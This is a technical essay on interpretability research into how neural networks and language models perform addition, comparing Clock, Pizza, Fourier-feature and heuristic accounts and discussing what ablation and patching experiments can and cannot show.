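The phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, over all φ from −π to π, is

(2/3) × cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the wave that the network needs. No single neuron has to double the angle, because the doubling comes out of the sum.

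In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The limit was 48% to 70%, which is far above the true error but still informative. It counts as evidence because a wrong description of the weights would be unlikely to give a useful guarantee. The pattern, in which every neuron has the same main frequency at its input and output, held in 100 of 151 networks.

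Across all the logits of the main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula only 86%, which seemed to contradict the Pizza. Yip and colleagues traced the gap to a weaker secondary wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)), which helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak.

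A modest amount of this term is enough to hide the Pizza mechanism. With x = w(a−b), the Pizza's factor |cos(x/2)| ranges from 0 to 1, but subtracting 0.42 cos(x) keeps it between 0.42 and 0.72. The logits then depend much less on distance and look more like a Clock's, although the network still averages the inputs and takes absolute values. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

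Zhong and colleagues saw circles at the doubled frequencies in the embedding, but concluded that they played no significant role because they gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. This experiment tests whether the extra circles are sufficient. Even if they are not, they can still improve the answers that the main circles give.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general description that covers both Clock and Pizza. The Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers that share no factors. Suppose c leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Then c is in both the list 3, 10, 17, … and the list 10, 23, 36, …, and the only number below 91 in both is 10.

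A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use looser lists called approximate cosets. Each list contains numbers that sit close together on the circle of a given frequency. At frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, 29, 37 and 45 are next to each other. The neighbours of 37 differ at other frequencies, so when the correct answer is 37, it is the only number on all the resulting lists.

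This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the network sums m waves of height 1 at random frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough. Since m grows with the logarithm of n, a much larger modulus needs only a few more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found this slow growth in Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and MLPs. They also replaced the inputs to neurons with fitted sine waves, and the networks kept 100% accuracy over a wide range of training settings.

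The comparison with the theorem itself has weaker support. Networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues take as strong evidence that networks imitate the theorem. However, 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91, which is also composite, showed no such preference. The researchers take this as evidence that networks do the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Because their account can accommodate both results, it gets little support from either. The prediction about the number of frequencies is a better test because it could have failed.

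### A shared geometry

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that ordinary and constant attention lead to the same algorithm. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied the inputs to each group, before the ReLU. In the first MLP layer, a neuron's input is approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the inputs to the group depend on two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotting them for every pair fills a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum share a point.

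Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a group of neurons in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in those neurons, and the points formed a disc, as they did in the Pizza network. In a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus.

They then compared hundreds of trained networks by finding the pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases should respond most strongly where a = b, so they measured how far each pair was from a = b. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the distributions of these distances for ordinary and constant attention differed by 0.07. Each differed by about 0.6 from the distribution for networks that receive the embeddings side by side.

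This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer give similar inputs to their first MLP layer, but they differ in other ways. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetry over all inputs and answers, ordinary and constant attention differed by 0.78 on the same measure. The groups were clearly distinct, although individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers had an additional wave in a + b, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak non-linear step.

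Two papers from the same group differ in emphasis. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* concludes that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both architectures, with Clock-like interactions emerging in later layers and logits. The second description fits the gradients better.

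### A majority vote among neurons

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how many inaccurate neurons can combine to give the right answer. The networks in this work have 512 neurons and no attention, and they add the vectors for the two inputs before the neurons receive them. Replacing ReLU with squaring makes the algebra exact. A neuron with input phase φ and output phase 2φ then contributes to the logit for c in proportion to

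cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on φ, so they favour different answers in different neurons. The "majority vote" happens when the network adds the neurons together. The first term accumulates, and the other two cancel if the phases are evenly spread.

The factor in front does not depend on φ, so the vote can't remove it. Suppose the network adds modulo 23 and uses all 11 frequencies equally. Up to a common scale, summing over the frequencies gives

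logit(c) = −1 + 11.5 × [c = a+b] + 5.75 × [c = 2a] + 5.75 × [c = 2b]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo 23 and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 9, the right answer is 3, with a logit of 10.5. The wrong answers 11 and 18, which are twice 17 and twice 9, have logits of 4.75, and all the others have −1. The network still chooses 3, but the formula predicts which mistakes should come closest, something that a simple ablation score would not reveal.

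The main experimental evidence comes from changing the activation function of a trained network. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and evenly spread phases should cancel the x term. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the researchers replaced ReLU with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing. A network that depended on the exact shape of ReLU would have failed more of these substitutions. The result also supports the numerical integration account, since both accounts rely on evenly spread phases and an output phase twice the input phase.

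The exact formula assumes that the network uses every frequency equally, so it does not describe the transformer with five key frequencies. Cancellation within each frequency could still occur in that transformer. The analysis also leaves out attention, which ordinary transformers have.

### Why the ablation cannot choose

Loss rises sharply when an experimenter deletes the key frequencies from the logits. The Clock and the Pizza both imply this result, because without those frequencies no term favours the right answer. The accounts based on numerical integration, approximate cosets and majority voting also imply it, and the claim about shared geometry leaves the same frequencies in the logits. The result therefore cannot refute any of them.

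E can't make one of them more probable than another either. For any two accounts A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The Clock and the Pizza both predict E with near certainty, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and E barely changes the odds between them. But E counts against accounts that predict a different result. For example, a lookup table that uses all 56 frequencies equally would lose only part of its signal after the deletion. Repeating the deletion on more networks would make us more confident in E but wouldn't help us choose between the two.

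We can show this exactly with the invented network that adds modulo 7 using frequencies 1 and 2. We multiply each wave by |cos(w(a−b)/2)| to make a Pizza version of the network, then compare the two networks' losses after deletion.

| Deletion | Pairs tested | Clock loss | Pizza loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both frequencies | all | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Frequency 2 only | a = b | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Frequency 2 only | a and b differ by 3 | 0.27 | 1.12 |

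Deleting both frequencies gives identical results in the two networks because all the logits become 0. Deleting one frequency gives different results, but the difference appears only when the experimenter sorts the pairs by distance. So even when one ablation result fits several proposed mechanisms, a more detailed ablation can distinguish between them.

### Are these rival mechanisms?

McCracken and colleagues reply that the accounts describe one algorithm at different levels of detail. They compare it to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of connected points, which is the same whether a programmer stores the waiting points in a linked list or a queue. Sager and colleagues make a similar distinction between an algorithm and its circuit. Their networks all used a Fourier algorithm, but standard training spread the computation over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons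 in the first layer, while equalising the size of the learning signal that each neuron received spread it over the equivalent of 254. The more spread-out networks tolerated the deletion of neurons better. Networks that use the same algorithm, in this broad sense, may therefore differ in how many neurons they can lose.

Most of the proposed mechanisms are compatible. Numerical integration explains how the MLP carries out a step of the Pizza algorithm, and the majority-vote account uses a sum over neurons to describe much the same cancellation. Approximate cosets describe the combined effect of the waves, however the network produces them. These accounts don't contradict each other about the value of any particular activation.

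Clock and Pizza conflict if both are claims about the vector that attention passes to the MLP. The Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, puts all input pairs with the same sum at the same point on a circle, while the Pizza puts them at different distances from the centre. The same vector cannot fit both descriptions, even if both algorithms are called "Fourier".

Activation patching could settle whether the network uses a Clock or a Pizza. An experimenter could take two pairs with the same sum but different distances, such as 10 + 10 and 1 + 19, and replace the attention output on the first pair with its value on the second. If attention has already computed a pure Clock, the patch should change nothing. If it has computed a Pizza's midpoint, the right answer's logit should change as the distance formula predicts. The experimenter could also fix the attention weights at their average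 values, which should disrupt a Clock that uses attention to multiply the inputs but not a Pizza that only adds them.

The disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found is evidence against a Clock that finishes its multiplication in the attention layer. It is weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' original proposal, in which the attention heads and the MLP each do part of the multiplication. On present evidence, ordinary transformers seem to use a mixture of Clock and Pizza, with mostly Pizza-like inputs to the MLP and some multiplication in attention.

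### Counting explanations of tiny networks

Modular addition might be an unusually ambiguous task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

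They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, requiring the gates to be consistent with the neurons' activity throughout the circuit.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if activity above 0.3 counts as "on", but AND if only activity above 0.7 counts. The neuron's own activity gives no reason to prefer either threshold, though the interpretation of later neurons may rule one out.

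Méloux and colleagues began with a candidate algorithm and searched for neurons that could carry its intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons always had the same effect on the output. This test is more demanding than ablation because the network must respond correctly to particular new values as well as fail when it loses the old ones.

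| Search in the XOR network | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Logic-gate interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Placements of two candidate algorithms in the network | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect placements, so even this stricter test did not single out an algorithm. The 45,543 interpretations are not all fundamentally different ways to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many circuits may differ only slightly.

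As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

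They also trained a larger MLP to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers. They could not search the earlier layers, so the count does not cover the whole network, but realistic input data did not remove the ambiguity in the layers they searched.

One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept multiple explanations if they predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. That is reasonable for someone who only needs to switch a behaviour off, but it means no longer claiming to have found the algorithm. Another is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one. One extra neuron is also a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

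They see more promise in stricter causal standards, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. They also recommend testing an explanation against several kinds of evidence. The work on modular addition supports this advice, since gradients, weights and the pattern of errors by distance revealed differences that did not show up in the loss after deletion. They allow that a unique explanation may still be unattainable, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

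XOR has only four possible inputs before the researchers add noise, so it constrains an explanation far less than addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 input pairs. Large language models face many more tasks and inputs, which might narrow the possible explanations further, but they also have far more components where an algorithm could be located. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at larger scales has to show that it does.

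## Sine and cosine features in language models that do arithmetic

A language model trained on ordinary text adds numbers without a modulus, and addition is a tiny part of what it learns. Its representations of numbers still contain sine and cosine waves, most strongly at periods of 2, 5 and 10 (a wave of period 10 repeats every ten numbers). Researchers have removed these waves, or the neurons that carry them, to test whether addition depends on them. Most of these removals are in middle layers, so later layers may receive unfamiliar input. Nanda and colleagues did not face this risk when they deleted frequencies from the toy network's logits.

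### Filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They first trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with neither number above 260, as reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. It then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

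GPT-2-XL has a single token for each whole number up to 520. An experimenter can therefore translate any layer's output directly into 521 number logits, and write those logits as a sum of waves with periods 520/k. Zhou and colleagues counted waves with k below 50 as low-frequency, which means periods longer than 10.4, and the rest as high-frequency. Let W be the matrix that turns a vector into number logits, F the matrix that turns logits into waves, and B a matrix that selects the unwanted waves. The filter replaces a layer's output x with the vector y closest to x that satisfies

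BFWy = 0

This linear projection zeroes the part of x that would add unwanted waves to the logits and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhou and colleagues applied it to all the attention layers, all the MLPs, or both.

| Layers filtered | Waves removed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7% | 0.007 |
| Attention | low | 99.1% | 0.035 |
| MLPs | low | 35.9% | 2.14 |
| Both | low | 5.9% | 4.08 |
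| Attention | high | 78.4% | 0.59 |
| MLPs | high | 98.1% | 0.12 |
| Both | high | 27.1% | 1.86 |

Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. Both results are consistent with low frequencies giving the rough size of the answer and high frequencies determining its last digit. For example, a high-frequency wave with period 2 can distinguish 108 from 107 but not from 208.

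The high-frequency filter did much more damage in the attention layers than in the MLPs, and the low-frequency filter did the reverse. General disruption would not easily produce that pattern, so the two filters also serve as controls for each other.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the answer, while attention layers mainly compute its remainder modulo numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. The last row of the table complicates this. Removing high frequencies from the attention layers alone lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLPs alone lowered it by 2, but removing them from both lowered it by 73. The MLPs' high frequencies evidently compensate for much of what the attention layers lose.

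The sine and cosine features are necessary to this trained model, but a network can learn to add fairly well without them. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, it didn't develop these features, yet it reached 94.4% accuracy and its wrong answers were off by no more than 2. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% accuracy from random weights, but 100% when they gave it token embeddings from a model trained on text and kept those embeddings fixed.

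The evidence is weaker for models that had no extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models that they prompted with four worked examples, but they did not filter out those periods. They also noted that 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-4's were multiples of 10, as they would expect if the short waves were intact and the long ones imprecise. But a model that added digit by digit and sometimes got the tens wrong would make the same errors. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence for that alternative, reporting that Levy and Geva identified separate groups of neurons for each decimal position and used them to explain typical single-digit mistakes.

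### Waves that carry no usable information

Finding waves in a model's embeddings is even weaker evidence that the model needs them for arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including recent ones such as Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same spikes appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

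A one-dimensional example, adapted from their proof, shows how a representation can contain a wave without determining a number's last digit. Each number below 100 is written as 10m + r, where r is its last digit, and represented by the single value m + r. Numbers ending in 3 then have a higher average value than numbers ending in 2, which produces a spike at period 10. But 12 and 3 are both represented by 3, so nothing can recover their last digits from that value.

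Fu and colleagues found the same in trained networks. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same text, then used a linear classifier to predict each number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and the LSTM about 0, although the LSTM had the stronger wave.

They call it "unreliable" to infer modular structure from such spikes, and cite both Nanda and colleagues and the 2024 work on GPT-2-XL as examples. The criticism is fair for the evidence from GPT-J and Phi-2, but less so for the toy network and the filtered GPT-2-XL, where removing the waves ruined the answers.

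### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a specific shape for the representation and tested it without training the models further. They gave three models every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

For each first number a, they recorded the residual stream at its token and used regression to find the matrix C that gave the best fit to

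stream at a ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list in brackets has nine entries. The sines and cosines trace circles, and the plain term a stretches a circle into a coil, or helix.

To test the fit, they ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, replaced the residual stream at the first number with the fitted vector for a, and measured how far the logits moved towards a + b. As baselines, they patched in a ninth-degree polynomial fit and a reconstruction from the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The helix, with or without its linear term, beat both baselines at most of the sizes tested in all three models. The full helix also beat the nine-direction reconstruction on numbers left out of the fitting, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. So the helix is sufficient to carry a into the sum when the rest of the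 model is intact.

The ablation removed the helix's directions from the stream at a's position in GPT-J. This did about as much damage as ablating the whole layer there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark take it as evidence that the helix is necessary for addition. It probably is, but the test doesn't tell us much about how GPT-J adds. The circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point, so removing it with the rest of the helix deletes much of the model's record of which number a is, and almost any method of addition would then fail. The test also doesn't show whether the shorter periods are needed, because they weren't removed separately.

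A helix in a + b described the activations well at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At some layers this nine-parameter helix did better than a reconstruction from 27 directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock, since the Clock has to produce such a helix. Their inference comes close to affirming the consequent, because other methods, including the Pizza, also end with waves in a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines, and that the Clock may be one of several methods in use.

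Kantamneni and Tegmark's closer study of GPT-J supports an account in which a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into logits. The account is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that adds best, because the helix for a + b fits that model less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the cause is Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals.

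### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama-3 models, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. The researchers first used activation patching to find the heads and MLPs that matter for arithmetic. When they mean-ablated everything else, this circuit scored 0.96 in Llama-3-8B, on a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a fully ablated one scores 0. The score measures the correct answer's logit relative to the highest logit, not the share of answers the circuit gets right.

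Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for a high score. Many of them respond to simple numerical patterns. On 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, a particular last digit or two equal numbers. The answer comes from many small contributions added together rather than from any single neuron, and Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule, though it accepted any rule that matched more than 60% of a neuron's strongest prompts.

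They tested the account with two ablations. In the first, they zeroed all the neurons for one rule and compared accuracy on prompts that satisfy the rule with accuracy on prompts that don't. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on the prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on the others. Part of this difference follows from how they chose the neurons. They assigned neurons to a rule because those neurons were most active on prompts that satisfy it, and zeroing a neuron that is already near zero changes little.

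In the second ablation, they predicted from each prompt which rules should apply to it and removed neurons for several of those rules at once. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. This is better evidence because it shows that the rules identify which neurons a given answer depends on. It also explains why accuracy fell only modestly in the first ablation, where the other rules that applied to a prompt still supported the right answer.

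Neither ablation shows that the model lacks an algorithm. Each neuron in the Pizza network that Yip and colleagues analysed is also active on only some inputs, and an experimenter could label those inputs with rules and get similar results. Nikankin and colleagues also argue that Llama-3-8B would not fail on some sums if it used a true algorithm, but a network that carried out an algorithm imprecisely would fail on some sums too.

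### An approximate path and a last-digit path

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. The researchers then trace how the substitute's units, called features, influence one another.

Researchers found two parallel paths in a language model adding 36 and 59. In the approximate path, features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the path for last digits, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so together the paths give the right answer.

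The last-digit feature is also active well outside explicit sums. Claude uses it to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the specific wrong answer follows from the feature's proposed role. But the researchers traced the computation in an imitation of the model, so the links they did not test by intervention are less certain.

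### Different descriptions of the same neurons

These accounts overlap more than their names suggest. Take a neuron that is 1 when the answer n leaves remainder r after division by 5, and 0 otherwise. Its activity is exactly

(1/5) × [1 + 2cos(2π(n−r)/5) + 2cos(4π(n−r)/5)]

so a "modulo 5" rule is a sum of waves with periods 5 and 2.5, and Zhou and colleagues found both periods to be unusually strong in GPT-2-XL. A rule such as "between 150 and 180" consists mostly of long waves. Filtering out long waves would therefore damage a bag of heuristics much as it damaged GPT-2-XL, by spoiling the size of the answer and sparing its last digit. It would do the same to Claude's two paths. The filtering results support a split between rough size and last digit, which all these accounts allow, and can't choose among them.

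Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" of the mechanism. The main disagreement is about how the model gets from a and b to features of a + b. It multiplies waves in the Clock account and applies many separately memorised rules in the heuristics account, while Claude seems to look up pairs of last digits. These mechanisms should fail in different ways when one part is damaged. Damaging a lookup entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors only in sums of numbers with those last digits, whereas damaging a multiplication of waves should cause errors in many kinds of sums.

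In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that waves and rules can describe the same neurons. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, the model that fits the Clock least well, on ordinary sums and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents months on a circle, which suggests that it adds modulo 12. To test this, they patched activity from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February", the month it would reach by counting to 14. Patching from the August question into a sum led it to answer 14. The model therefore adds first and then converts the sum to a month, and the circle of months plays no apparent part in the addition.

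Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs of each group add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo the group's period, much as neurons jointly double the angle in the Pizza network.

Individually, the same neurons seem to follow rules. One fires when one number is even and the other is odd, and another fires when both are even. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. A third neuron multiplies a signal for "the hour is a multiple of 5" by a signal for "the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5". This rule is narrow, but it is also a product of two periodic signals, which supports the suspicion about gated MLPs.

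### How much the features recover

Researchers could remove everything in the toy network that their description didn't cover, and the network still worked, sometimes better. In the corresponding tests on language models, the descriptions account for less of the model's performance.

| Network | What the experimenters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Replaced the inputs to 1% of neurons with fitted waves, mean-ablated the rest | About 75% of the performance with real inputs |
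| Llama-3.1-8B | Kept 28 neurons in one MLP, zeroed the rest of that MLP | Accuracy fell from 95% to 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zeroed the 28 neurons | Accuracy fell from 95% to 24% |

GPT-J completed about 80% of prompts correctly when the same 1% of neurons received their real inputs, so the fitted waves lose about a quarter of even this reduced network's accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition, but the other layers stayed intact, so the result doesn't show how well the waves describe the rest of the model. Feucht and colleagues think they missed neurons with long periods, because the errors when they kept only the 28 came mostly from sums of two large numbers. They also had to scale the waves to ten times their natural size to steer the model towards a chosen sum, and suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation.

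A close fit to a model's activations is poor evidence of a working algorithm unless the fit also reproduces the model's answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of the variation in the 50 directions they used. Yet adding numbers by their positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums under 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work by Štefánik and colleagues, who found that they could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves. This is consistent with the model using the waves, but whatever distorts the representation could also cause the errors in another way.

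In a language model, unlike in the toy network, an ablation could harm either arithmetic in particular or the model in general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in earlier work, ablating arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. That makes general disruption a less likely explanation for the drop. However, Llama-3.1-8B also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours, and Claude also uses its last-digit feature for citations and tables of astronomical measurements. A test of other abilities can therefore make an ablation look more selective than it is if the test omits tasks that involve addition but don't look like arithmetic.

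## Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Nobody knows exactly how a language model adds, so it is hard to judge how much an ablation reveals about the process. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by experimenting on a chip that engineers understand completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists damage parts of a brain, and asked whether the results would lead to a correct account of how the chip works.

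### Three games and 3,510 transistors

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do its computing, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours". For each transistor, they forced the input high, which kept the switch on, then started each game and checked whether the system drew the first frame.

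| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Each of the 186 transistors in the third row is necessary for only one of the three games. The choice of replacement matters here too. A transistor that has to be on throughout start-up would count as unnecessary, because forcing it on changes nothing.

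The chip's transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. A game depends on a transistor if its start-up code happens to use it in a way that matters.

Suppose a damaged transistor holds the carry out of a binary adder's ones column at 0. The adder then gives 0 for 1 + 1, because the carry is lost, but it still gives 4 for 2 + 2, which involves no carry from the ones column. If Donkey Kong computes 1 + 1 while starting and Space Invaders computes 2 + 2, only Donkey Kong fails. Yet the transistor does the same job in both games, and Space Invaders might depend on it a minute later.

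Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same operation at every step. The small network that adds modulo 113 comes close to doing this, which is one reason its ablations are easier to interpret than a language model's. Jonas and Kording add that a better theory would also have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

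### Performing, supplying and enabling

Removing a part of a microprocessor can stop it from adding two numbers for several reasons. The part may perform the addition, as an adder does. It may supply one of the numbers, as a register does by storing a number until the chip needs it. Or it may maintain a background condition, such as electrical power, that almost everything on the chip requires. The addition fails in every case, so ablation alone doesn't show which role the part played.

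Activation patching can distinguish some of them. Suppose a network computes 3 + 4, and an experimenter replaces one component's activity with the activity it had when the network computed 10 + 20.

| What the component does | Answer after ablation | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the two numbers | wrong | 30 |
| Supplies the first number | wrong | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Provides a constant that later layers rely on | wrong | 7, unchanged |

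These are idealised results, in which nothing else in the network contributes to the answer. A shared bottleneck that every finished answer has to pass through would also give 30 after patching. To distinguish a bottleneck from a component that adds, the experimenter has to check whether the component's input already contains the sum.

Geneticists make a related distinction between permissive and instructive parts. *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) explains it with a car, which won't run without petrol or without an accelerator pedal. Pressing the pedal harder makes the car go faster, but a full tank makes it go no faster than a half-full one. Petrol is therefore permissive and the pedal is instructive, and you can only find this out by increasing each of them as well as removing it.

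*On Fallacies in Neuroscience* (Bernard, 2020) describes a paper that skipped this step. The researchers found that removing a certain gene increased cell death after a brain injury, and concluded that the gene's protein is "neuroprotective". That word suggests a treatment, but they had compared only the presence and absence of the protein, so they had no evidence that more of it would save more cells.

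### Single and double dissociation

Testing other tasks helps rule out general failures such as a loss of power. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another, but the impaired task may simply be more demanding. Suppose speaking and understanding speech draw on the same resource, and speaking needs 80% of the normal supply while understanding needs only 30%. Damage that cuts the supply to 50% will stop speaking and spare understanding, even if the damaged area had no special connection with speaking.

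A double dissociation adds a second kind of damage with the opposite effect. The standard example, as *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it, is that damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs the production of speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof, by Schmidt and Biafora, that no single resource can explain such a pattern if more of the resource never makes either task worse:

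1. Production is worse after Broca damage than after Wernicke damage, so Broca damage must leave less of the resource.
2. Comprehension is better after Broca damage than after Wernicke damage, so Broca damage must leave more of the resource.
3. Both cannot be true.

The filtering of GPT-2-XL came close to a double dissociation, since removing long waves and removing short waves led to different kinds of error.

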